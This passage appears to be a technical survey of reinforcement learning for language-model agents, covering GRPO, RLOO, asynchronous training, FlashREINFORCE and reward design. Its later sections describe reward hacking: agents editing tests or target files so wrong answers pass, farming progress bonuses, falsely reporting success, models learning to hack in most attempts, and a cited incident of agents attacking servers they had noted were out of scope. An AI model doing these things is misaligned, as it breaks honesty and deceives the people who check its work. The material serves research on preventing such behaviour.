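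Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) made the early case for premise 2 in *Back to Basics*. They expected a pretrained policy to have much less noisy gradients than a randomly initialised game player, because it puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. Bootstrapping would then add bias to reduce noise that was already mild. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on human preference data with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and reward rose with each increase. This is evidence against bootstrapping but not against critics in general, because the run with $\lambda=1$ still subtracted a learned baseline. Later measurements of how poorly critics predict on long outputs support the premise more directly.

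*Back to Basics: Revisiting REINFORCE Style Optimization for Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) reported that REINFORCE-style methods without a critic beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue. It treated each response as a single action, arguing that a critic's value estimates for partial responses are unnecessary when the only real reward comes at the end.

The work above concerned single responses. Premise 1 still holds for agents, but training memory is often not what limits the run. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter agent on software tasks. Producing the episodes took 4.5 to 5.7 times as long as the updates, even though it used two to four times as many GPUs. Premise 2 is less secure for agents. Ahmadian and colleagues accept that some bias is worth having in a highly random environment, and tools and users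 make an agent's environment more random than it is for a single response.

Premise 3 holds least well for agents. With 128 episodes per update, groups of four cover only 32 tasks. The group's average can't be computed until the slowest attempt finishes, and a conversation with a real customer can't be repeated to form a group. Software environments also crash. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI, excludes attempts that fail for this reason. If more than half of the group is valid, it fills the gaps with copies of valid attempts, and otherwise it discards the group. Finally, the average is a suitable baseline only at the start of the task. After thirty turns, the attempts have reached different situations, and one number can't be the right baseline for all of them.

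### RLOO and GRPO

Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, compares each of $G$ attempts with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Leaving out the attempt's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the action, which is the condition for an unbiased gradient. GRPO uses the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

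Including the attempt's own reward in the baseline does little harm, because before the division by the standard deviation it only multiplies RLOO's advantage by the constant $(G-1)/G$.

RLOO puts its advantage into the plain policy gradient. GRPO puts its advantage into PPO's clipped objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\Big]$$

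Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens the policy wrote in attempt $i$, and $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. The InstructGPT recipe included the KL penalty in the reward, but GRPO keeps it as a separate term, so it does not affect the advantage.

Suppose the search agent makes four attempts at one question and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

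| Attempt | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1 |

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If attempt 1 consists of a 12-token query, a 5-token command to open a page and a 40-token answer, all 57 tokens get +1. In the earlier example with a critic, the three steps of a successful attempt were assigned advantages of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4.

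Comparing attempts within a group can still assign some of the credit correctly. Suppose attempts 1 and 2 began with the same query, and attempt 2 failed only because the agent misread the page. The query gets +1 in attempt 1 and −1 in attempt 2, so the two updates cancel. But if attempt 1 also contained a pointless second search that no other attempt made, training makes that search more likely.

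GRPO compares each sample with others in its group, so developers often run it with far more samples per prompt than PPO, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The extra samples offset part of the savings from dropping the critic. In the original experiments, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on harder ones (MATH).

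### When every attempt gets the same score

If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The developer has run four episodes, but their rewards contribute nothing to the update.

If the policy solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ attempts succeed or all fail is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With four attempts, this is 12.5% at $p=0.5$ and 66% at $p=0.9$. Sixteen attempts reduce the chance at $p=0.9$ to 19%, but take four times as much compute. The problem also grows as training succeeds, because more tasks become easy.

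DAPO, a variant of GRPO by Qiying Yu and colleagues (2025), samples more prompts than it needs and discards the groups with uniform scores. This keeps the batch full of useful groups, but generating the discarded attempts still takes time. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 192 seconds of sampling per step for DAPO, against 104 for GRPO. After the full training run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 39.8% on five mathematics tests with DAPO, which took 905 GPU-hours, and 37.9% with GRPO, which took 528.

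Their alternative is to predict the difficulty beforehand. A small text classifier learns from each group's average reward, and the policy attempts only prompts with a predicted success rate between 0.2 and 0.8. Replacing DAPO's oversampling with this filter, while keeping DAPO's other changes, gave 40.3% in 530 GPU-hours. The filter's gains were smaller with plain GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, at 0.3 to 1.5 points across three training sets. The classifier predicts the expected reward at the start of an attempt, as a critic does for the first state. The method therefore reintroduces a learned predictor of reward, though a very small one that chooses tasks and isn't used to compute the advantages.

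### What the divisions change

Dividing by the standard deviation looks like harmless rescaling, but the divisor differs from task to task. With pass-or-fail rewards and a large group it is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A task's contribution to the plain policy gradient is $\nabla p$, the slope of its success rate, and GRPO changes this to

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

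GRPO therefore maximises a different function of the success rate. The multiplier is 2 for a task the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. The extra weight may be welcome when successes are rare, but it is harder to justify for tasks the policy has almost mastered.

The division by $T_i$ has a subtler effect. A baseline $b$ leaves the average gradient alone only if nothing else in the term depends on the response, and the length does. With $b$ held fixed and clipping ignored, the update follows the slope of

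$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{R-b}{T}\Big].$$

With $b=0.5$, a failure contributes −0.005 if it is 100 tokens long and −0.0005 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The policy can therefore improve this objective by making its failures longer, without solving anything. Making its successes shorter also improves the objective.

Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) removed both divisions in Dr. GRPO. DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation but averages the loss over all tokens, so every token has the same weight regardless of the attempt's length. A long failed attempt therefore has a large total weight, which can also cause problems, as the FlashREINFORCE experiments below show.

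### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made GRPO popular. Its first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no human demonstrations in between. A program rewarded mathematics answers that matched the correct ones and code that passed test cases, and a second rule rewarded the required format. Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. In 10,400 updates, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the model's most common answer over several attempts was scored. The responses also grew much longer, and in them the model checked its work and tried other approaches.

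The developers avoided learned reward models on these problems because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training, and because retraining the models to keep up would have required more computation and complicated the process. Both reasons concern the source of the reward, not the choice of GRPO over PPO.

The final R1 model's training included a stage that used learned rewards where no rule was available. One reward model, trained on 66,000 preference pairs, scored helpfulness, and another, trained on 106,000 labelled responses, scored safety. This stage also used GRPO to compute advantages. The developers applied the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

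They also set the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, compared with PPO's usual 0.2. A token's probability could then grow elevenfold before clipping had any effect. They report that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse. This may be partly because they sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had already changed 15 times by the last batch.

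### Why agent training became asynchronous

Synchronous training alternates between generating a batch of episodes and updating the policy on it. This works tolerably well when all responses take about the same time. But one agent episode may end in seconds while another waits minutes for a tool, and the training GPUs sit idle until the slowest episode ends.

Asynchronous training runs the agents and the trainer on separate GPUs, so the agents work without a break and the trainer performs an update whenever enough finished episodes have arrived. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared synchronous and asynchronous training on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Twelve thousand updates took 165 hours synchronously and 69 hours asynchronously. Halfway through, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 48.9% with synchronous training and 48.8% with asynchronous training. The comparison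 involved no tools, whose delays should make the time saving larger.

Generating episodes remains slow even on separate GPUs. When Zhu and colleagues raised the number of GPUs producing software episodes from 16 to 24, the time per batch fell by only 10.3%. They estimate that generation would remain slower than training even with unlimited GPUs.

The faster schedule causes policy lag, which was already a problem in OpenAI Five. The lag can also vary within an episode. In the system that Hu, Li and colleagues describe, agents receive new weights mid-task, so an agent that starts a task under one version of the policy continues it under the next. Such an episode has no single "old policy" to use in PPO's ratio.

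### How lag strains clipping

Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in their preference training, and that removing it made no real difference. When the policy that generates the samples lags behind the policy being trained, PPO's probability ratios no longer start at 1, and many are already outside the clipping range before the first gradient step.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.01 when the agent wrote it and has 0.05 now, so its ratio is 5. If the episode succeeded, clipping removes the token's gradient. If it failed, with an advantage of −1, PPO's minimum selects the unclipped term, −5, and the token's gradient is five times what it would be at a ratio of 1. Leaving the ratio unclipped in failed episodes is sensible when the policy has changed little, but for old episodes it gives the largest gradients to the tokens whose probabilities have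 risen most.

There are several replacements. GSPO, by Chujie Zheng and colleagues (2025), uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$\rho_i=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/T_i}$$

In a 100-token response where one token has a ratio of 5 and the rest have 1, the geometric mean is 1.016, so a single odd token can no longer dominate. Clipping applies to the whole response or not at all. However, opposite changes cancel. If half the tokens have doubled in probability and half have halved, the ratio is exactly 1 even though the policy has changed substantially.

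GLM-5's developers keep a ratio for each token in agent training, but they ignore any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed band, whatever the sign of its advantage. PPO's clip does this on only one side of the band, depending on that sign. Under GLM-5's rule, the token with a ratio of 5 would be ignored in both failed and successful episodes. The ratio's denominator is the probability that the software running the agent recorded when it sampled the token, since recomputing it would mean storing many old versions of the policy. This only works if the trainer receives the exact tokens, because converting an episode to text and back can shift the boundaries between tokens, so that the recorded probabilities no longer match them.

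The system also records which versions of the policy contributed to each episode and discards the whole episode if the oldest version is too many updates behind.

### FlashREINFORCE

If a group must wait for its slowest member, one way out is to have no groups. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, train agents asynchronously with one attempt per prompt and no critic. They subtract the average reward of the batch, which may contain 128 different tasks:

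$$A_i=R_i-\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}R_j$$

When the baseline is the batch average and half of the batch succeeds, every success gets an advantage of +0.5 and every failure −0.5. This baseline does not account for task difficulty, so a success on a task that the policy always solves also gets +0.5, although there is nothing to learn from it. Such updates average out over many attempts, but they add noise. Using the average of four attempts at that task as the baseline would give each attempt an advantage of zero, but it would take three more episodes, which could have been used for other tasks.

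Each episode then has to pass a test of how far the policy has moved since the agent produced it. Let $p$ be the probability of a token when the agent sampled it and $q$ its probability now. The drift at that token is

$$d=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The trainer averages $d$ over the episode and drops the episode if the average exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.01 in the experiments. Unlike a ratio, $d$ is large only when much probability has moved. A token that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 2 but a drift of just 0.0003. A token that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2, on the edge of PPO's usual range, and a drift of 0.02. Opposite changes cannot cancel in the average because $d$ is never negative. However, $d$ can still miss shifts in probability among tokens that the agent did not choose.

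The reason for judging whole episodes is that a ratio corrects only the choice of a token, while the text before that token still comes from the old policy. Hu and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the estimated reward is at most $A_{\max}T^2\bar\kappa$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, $T$ the number of tokens and $\bar\kappa$ a worst-case measure of the average drift per token. At the same drift per token, doubling the episode length quadruples the bound. Masking one token doesn't correct this error, because later tokens still follow it in the text.

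With $m_i$ equal to 1 for accepted episodes and 0 for the rest, the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{m_iA_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}.$$

It has no clipping and no reference model, and the trainer uses each batch for one update.

Dr. GRPO removed the division by $T_i$, but Hu and colleagues argue that a batch average needs it. Suppose there are equal numbers of successes, each 1,000 tokens long, and failures, each 3,000. If every token counts the same, the failures have three times the total weight, and the update mostly pushes probabilities down. In general, the imbalance equals the covariance of reward and length divided by the average length, here −0.25. Dividing by $T_i$ gives each episode the same weight and brings the imbalance to zero. The incentive to lengthen failures remains in theory, but responses grew shorter during Hu and colleagues' longest run, so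 it was evidently not the main influence on length there.

#### Results

The cleanest test compares the batch average with a group average, keeping everything else the same, including the drift test and the division by length. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on either 128 problems with one attempt each or 32 problems with four attempts each. Over about 4,000 updates, the batch average was ahead by 0.43 points on AIME problems, though towards the end the group average was ahead by 0.22. Both gaps are smaller than the usual change from one evaluation to the next. But the model initially solved each training problem between 20% and 80% of the time. A batch average is a better guess for such problems than for a mix of trivial and nearly impossible ones, so the comparison somewhat favours the batch average.

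For tool use, the researchers trained two models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Accuracy is the average over three test sets.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Tool calls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.3 | 0.00 |
| | FlashREINFORCE | 37.0 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | GRPO | 60.3 | 1.19 |
| | FlashREINFORCE | 67.1 | 1.94 |

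The smaller model stopped using the interpreter within about 200 steps of GRPO training. On the larger model, FlashREINFORCE outperformed GRPO even though its policy lag was about eight updates, compared with one for GRPO. Besides using groups, the GRPO runs differed in their clipping and in their division by the standard deviation. These other parts of the method are a more likely cause of GRPO's weaker results than the groups, because the controlled test found hardly any difference between the two averages.

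On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 98.3% of familiar games and 96.5% of new ones after 12,800 training episodes. Published figures for GRPO are 78.6% and 76.8%. Another method with one attempt per prompt and no critic had reached 90.5% and 86.3%, so using a single attempt alone does not explain the result. These baselines come from another group's synchronous runs, which makes the size of the lead hard to interpret. A comparison on five mathematics tests has the same weakness. FlashREINFORCE averaged 38.0% against GRPO's 36.3%, with half as many episodes, but its lead comes entirely from one test, and GRPO averaged slightly higher across the other four.

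#### Ablations

Hu and colleagues also replaced one part of the method at a time. The runs used different models and tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Part of the method | Replacement | Result with the original | Result with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures count against the policy | Only successes count | 36.2% accuracy, 3.30 tool calls | 9.8% accuracy, no tool calls |
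| Equal weight for each episode | Equal weight for each token | 17.2% of responses hit the length limit | 45.3% hit the limit |
| Drift test on whole episodes | Same test on single tokens | 53.1% on AMC23, stable | 26.3% on AMC23, collapsed |
| Drift test | No drift test | 33.7% on AIME | 30.6% on AIME |
| One update per fresh batch | Four updates from a larger batch | 28.5% accuracy | 26.8% accuracy |

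Some of these failures appear late in training. The run that applied the test to single tokens reached 51.9% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, before it collapsed at around 1,200 updates. The gap in the fourth row opened only after about 4,000 updates, well past the point where many published comparisons end.

The third row of the ablation shows that masking single tokens failed in one small model at one threshold, which is not enough evidence to reject the practice. GLM-5's developers mask single tokens and trained a far larger model successfully, though they also discard entire old episodes and mask by ratio rather than by drift.

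The episodes in these tests were short for agents, with at most ten rounds of tool use in the Python tasks and 50 actions in ALFWorld. Using a single advantage for all of an episode's tokens becomes cruder as episodes get longer, especially when a failed episode contains many good steps. Hu and colleagues tried to avoid penalising those steps by ignoring the tokens in failed episodes that the policy had been most certain about. Ignoring 10% of the tokens raised the smaller tool agent's best accuracy from 37.0% to 39.4%, but ignoring 80% lowered it to 32.2%, and the agent almost stopped calling the tool. They concede that a learned critic, as in the single-attempt method SAO, can divide credit among turns more finely.

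## What the reward must capture in a multi-step task

The methods above take the reward as given. This is reasonable for a question with one right answer, because a program can compare the model's answer with the right one. But an agent also changes things as it works, by editing files, moving money or sending messages, and then reports on what it did. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* defines an agent's reward as one amount for completing the task, other amounts for progress at individual steps, and zero otherwise. Deciding what counts as completion or progress is the hard part.

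An agent can pass a simple check without doing what the developer wanted. A coding agent asked to make a failing test suite pass might edit the tests instead of fixing the code. A support agent might refund the right customer but also change another customer's address. A research agent asked whether a claim is true might find nothing useful and guess correctly.

### Final states, side effects and broken rules

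The coding agent was supposed to produce a working program, and a passing test suite is only evidence of one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment where a wrong answer can pass the test. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, it can write 3 × 7 + 5. It writes its expression into a file that also holds the numbers and the target, and a second file tests the result. The model can edit both files, so it can make the test return "true" for any expression, or change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7.

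Running a clean copy of the test file would stop the first cheat but not the second, because the altered target is in the other file. Khalifa and colleagues computed a true score, which they kept out of training, by checking the expression against the original numbers and target. In real software, too, everything the check reads, apart from the work itself, should come from a copy the agent cannot change.

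For the support agent, a check that looks only for the refund returns 1. Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, use a stricter reward for agents that call tools over several turns:

$$R=R_{\text{state}}\times R_{\text{action}}$$

The state factor is 1 only if the final database or file system matches the one that a reference sequence of actions produces. The changed address breaks the match, so the reward is 0. The action factor is 1 only if every essential call in the reference sequence appears in the episode with the correct parameters. If the company requires an identity check before any refund, an agent that skips the check may still leave the database in the correct state, in which case only the action factor would be 0.

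This reward has gaps too. The final database does not show whether the agent read another customer's record, sent an email, or changed the address and then changed it back. A strict comparison can also reject good work, such as a case note worded differently from the reference, so the developer has to decide which fields must match.

Multiplying the two factors gives a completed task no reward if the agent broke a rule along the way, whereas averaging them would still give it half. Such rules matter outside training as well. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. The paper suggests that rewards that favour rule-breaking could contribute to such incidents.

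A strict pass-or-fail reward is also sparse, and a group in which every attempt fails gives GRPO no training signal. To address this, Zhong and colleagues first train the policy to produce good or bad attempts depending on a marker in the prompt, then mix both markers within each group. When both methods started from the same pretrained policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85% accuracy on multi-turn tool tasks with this approach, compared with 73.75% with ordinary GRPO. The gain was much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 46.25% to 48.75%.

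### Partial credit

Another answer to sparse rewards is to pay for partly correct work. *MATCH* (2026) contrasts tool-use rewards that are simply pass or fail with ones that score the tool's name, its parameter names and their values separately. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, use the second kind. Their correctness score is

$$R_{\text{correct}}=6\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}-3,$$

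so it runs from −3 to 3, and the correct output format adds 1. Suppose the reference call refunds $40 on order 118. There is one point for the tool's name, one for the parameter names and one for each of the two values. An agent that refunds $45 on order 118 earns three points out of four, for a correctness score of 1.5. An agent that refunds $40 on order 119, which belongs to someone else, also scores 1.5. The partial credit reflects how closely the call resembles the reference, and takes no account of how much harm the error does.

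The extra detail still helps when teaching a model to write correct calls. After GRPO training on 4,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, rose from 42.0% to 58.4%. Imitation training on the same examples instead lowered it from 42.0% to 36.5%. But GRPO training raised accuracy on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks only from 4.3% to 18.1%. Qian and colleagues split their training dialogues into single steps and scored each one against a reference call, so the reward never depended on whether a whole task succeeded.

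In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead give partial credit for the final result. Their 122-billion-parameter agent works in a Linux terminal, and its reward is the number of checks that pass at the end, divided by 20. They used the number rather than the percentage because they wrote more checks for harder tasks. Passing 10 of 20 checks therefore earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1.

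The count weights all checks equally. If 19 checks test a new feature and the twentieth confirms that the customer data are still there, an agent that deletes the data can earn a reward of 0.95. A check like the twentieth should multiply the count rather than add to it.

With this reward and PPO, the agent's success rate on the test set Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. In an earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward, it rose only from 43.8% to 47.2%. That run also used different tasks, a weaker starting model and an untrained critic, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from partial credit.

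### Turns, money and when to ask

Tool calls take time and money, but subtracting a penalty for each one can teach the agent to guess instead of searching. Suppose the research agent is right 90% of the time after 20 searches, and 50% of the time if it guesses at once. A penalty of 0.02 per search reduces the average reward for doing the research to $0.9-0.4=0.5$, the same as for guessing, and any higher penalty makes guessing the better policy.

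Bonuses for using tools can fail in the opposite direction. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested a bonus for successful tool use on an agent that reasons about images. The share of attempts with at least one tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy barely improved. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect without an explicit bonus. In their experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, episode length grew uncontrollably because more turns gave the agent more chances to pass another check. They monitored the 122-billion-parameter run for this problem and did not see it.

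Rewarding longer reasoning hurt Qian and colleagues' smallest model. They added a bonus that grew with the length of the model's reasoning, up to 512 tokens, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy fell from 46.2% to 33.2%. When none of the available tools was suitable, it correctly declined to call one only 4.5% of the time, down from 56.4%. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about 4 points of overall accuracy, while a Llama model of the same size gained 1.

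An agent also has to know when to ask for missing information. One of the models that Qian and colleagues trained received a request for a cinema ticket in San Jose at 11 at night, with no film named. It asked for the film and the date instead of inventing them, although the reward had no term for asking. Training had mixed effects on how often the models correctly declined to use a tool. The rate rose from 56.0% to 84.9% in the 3-billion-parameter model but fell from 82.5% to 56.4% in the smallest one, which before training had often failed to call tools even when it needed them.

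How sure the agent should be before it acts depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a correct booking earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for trying the user's patience. Asking first and then booking correctly earns 0.9, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. If a wrong booking instead loses 2 points, acting with confidence $p$ earns $p-2(1-p)$ on average, and the threshold rises to about 97%. The training environment also needs someone to answer questions, such as a simulated user, because the policy learns never to ask if a question just ends the episode with a reward of 0.

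### Lucky answers and false reports

If the reward only compares the agent's answer with the correct one, a lucky guess gets full marks. Good research scores higher than guessing on average, so training still favours it. But a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and each lucky guess reinforces the behaviour that led to it.

One remedy is to also reward the agent for finding evidence. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that searches once and then answers. A correct answer earned 1, correct formatting 0.2, a working search call 0.2, and search results that contained the answer 0.5. With correct formatting, a lucky guess without a search would earn 1.2, while a correct answer after a successful search would earn 1.9, even if the agent didn't use what it found.

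When the agent was rewarded only for a correct answer, training collapsed. It stopped searching and producing the required format, and it scored 0 on the validation questions. With all the rewards added into one score, it answered 33.5% correctly. Calculating a separate advantage for the search turn raised this to 50.1%. That gain came from dividing the credit differently rather than from adding information to the reward.

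Wei and colleagues also trained search agents with PPO, using a 120-billion-parameter language model to judge each turn. Accuracy averaged 44.7% over seven question sets, compared with 43.2% when the reward depended only on the final answer. The share of correctly formatted outputs also rose, from 89.5% to 99.9%. Because a badly formatted answer can count as wrong, better formatting may explain much of the small gain in accuracy.

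They also tried training on each turn as a separate example. With the judge's scores, this produced high single-turn rewards but an average accuracy of only 29.3%. The policy had learned to write turns that the judge scored highly but that often did not lead to the right answer.

The agent's closing report needs its own check. After editing the tests, the coding agent can truthfully write that all tests pass, and the user will take this to mean that the program works. A reward based only on the final state does not depend on the report at all, while a judge that reads only the report can give full reward to a false claim of success. A better check compares each claim with the log of what the agent did.

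The reward must also make admitting failure worthwhile. Suppose success earns 1, an honest report of failure 0.2 and a false claim of success 0. An agent with a 15% chance of success earns 0.2 if it gives up at once. If it tries first and reports honestly, it earns $0.15+0.85\times0.2=0.32$ on average. Trying is therefore better as long as any penalty for the attempt is less than 0.12.

### What each source of reward misses

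The table compares four sources of reward on the three cases.

| Source of reward | Coding agent edits the tests | Support agent alters another account | Research agent guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Catch it if they use clean copies of all the files they need | Catch it only if a test covers other accounts | Miss it |
| Comparison of the final state | Catches changed test files but cannot assess new code | Catches it | Misses it |
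| Judge model with a rubric | Can catch it if the judge sees the edits | Can catch it if the judge sees the tool calls | Can catch it by looking for evidence |
| Reward model trained on finished answers | Misses it unless the answer mentions the edits | Misses it unless the answer mentions the change | Usually misses it |

Hidden tests stop an agent from writing a program that just returns the values in the visible tests. But they can't catch errors in behavior they don't test, and an agent can unfairly lose reward when they check for something the instructions didn't ask for. When Yang and colleagues had a language model audit 15,000 automatically written terminal tasks, it initially rejected 5,847 and marked another 3,251 as borderline. Grounds for rejection included requirements missing from the instructions, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution, and checks too weak to establish that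 the agent had done the task. The researchers repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again.

Rewarding an agent by comparing databases requires a simulated system and a known correct end state. This works for refunds and bookings, but a research report or a new program has no single correct end state.

A judge with a rubric can assess such work and read the whole episode, but it introduces its own errors. Pan and colleagues report that a judge can favor text from its own model and that the order in which it sees the candidates can affect its judgment. Zhang argues that a judge's score for an intermediate step is only a stand-in for that step's real contribution, unless someone has compared the scores with what happens when the agent continues from there or takes a different action.

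In an experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, rewarding a model for good answers about rules evidently did not ensure that it followed them in other settings. They wrote a short set of rules for a 20-billion-parameter model, including one against gaming evaluations and one requiring honesty. The model learned the rules from documents and examples, and then from 60 steps of GRPO in which a judge model compared its answers with the rules. Afterwards it gamed the scoring less often on single-turn tasks that described a flawed scoring method, but it cheated about as often as before on coding tasks that were impossible to pass honestly. On a separate test of honesty, it lied less often after training on the documents and examples, but its rate of lying returned close to the original level after GRPO.

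A learned reward model trained on comparisons of finished answers has even less information, because the altered address appears nowhere in the answer. It is also vulnerable to the over-optimisation described earlier, and DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided such models on problems where a rule could check the answer. But for tone or helpfulness, there may be no better source of reward than a judge or a reward model.

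Yang and colleagues used their judge to select tasks before training and computed the reward by running tests. A judge used this way can still make mistakes, but the policy cannot learn to exploit them because the judge never scores the policy's work.

### Potential-based shaping

A reward given only at the end gives the agent no guidance during the task. A bonus for progress, such as 0.1 each time a test starts passing, provides some, but the agent can collect it repeatedly by breaking a working test and repairing it. Doing this eleven times earns 1.1, more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task.

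The problem is older than language models. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards its goal and learned to ride in circles, because it received more reward on every lap and no penalty for riding away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to bonuses of the wrong form and described a form that avoids them. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$, called a *potential*, that estimates how good a state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

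$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward. This is the temporal-difference error without the reward term, and with the potential in place of the critic's forecast. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0.1 times the number of passing tests and there is no discounting, repairing a test adds 0.1 to the reward and breaking one subtracts 0.1. Breaking a test and then repairing it therefore earns nothing. However often the agent breaks and repairs tests, the bonuses add up to 0.1 times the net change in the number of passing tests.

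This stops the farming, but rewarding the net change can still alter which policy is best. Suppose 4 of 10 tests pass at the start, and only a complete solution earns the final reward of 1. A cautious patch always ends with 9 tests passing. A rewrite passes all 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise passes none.

| | Cautious patch | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 0 | 0.4 |
| With a bonus for the net change | 0.5 | 0.4 |
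| With the final potential set to zero | −0.4 | 0 |

The final reward alone favours the rewrite, but the bonus for the net change favours the patch. A developer who values partial solutions may want that. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the potential must be zero once the episode ends to leave the original preference unchanged. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has reached. Both options lose the same 0.4, the potential of the starting state, so the rewrite is again ahead by 0.4. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the general result for episodes of fixed length without discounting, where shaping changes the average reward only by a constant that does not depend on the policy.

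This guarantee also limits what shaping can do. Without discounting, the shaped return from step $t$ onwards is $R-\Phi(s_t)$, where $R$ is the final reward, so the potential acts as a baseline, and a good one reduces noise. Shaping makes no difference to GRPO with one score per episode, because every attempt at a task starts from the same state and subtracting the group average removes $\Phi(s_0)$. Only methods that use the rewards at single steps can benefit. *PGPO* (2026) does this by estimating potentials from the results of several attempts and turning their differences into advantages.

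The potential does not have to be accurate for the guarantee to hold, so a language model can supply it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that when a language model writes step rewards of any other form, its errors can change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that rewarding each milestone only once stops the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly but can still change which episodes it prefers, while a bonus at every step favours long episodes.

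Shaping also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the final reward. An agent that rewrites the tests gets no net reward from the potential, but it still receives the reward of 1 for finishing.

### Reward hacking during training

Khalifa and colleagues used their number game to measure how often models learn to cheat. Training rewarded models for passing a test and using the correct format. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the test but failed a check against the original problem.

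When eight models were trained directly with GRPO, only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the real task, even though they could have used the same loophole. The researchers then trained models to imitate solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before GRPO. They kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

After this imitation stage, the models hardly ever hacked, but several began hacking more often within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of the larger ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked in more than 96% of attempts in the final evaluation. The hacking rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero, so the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

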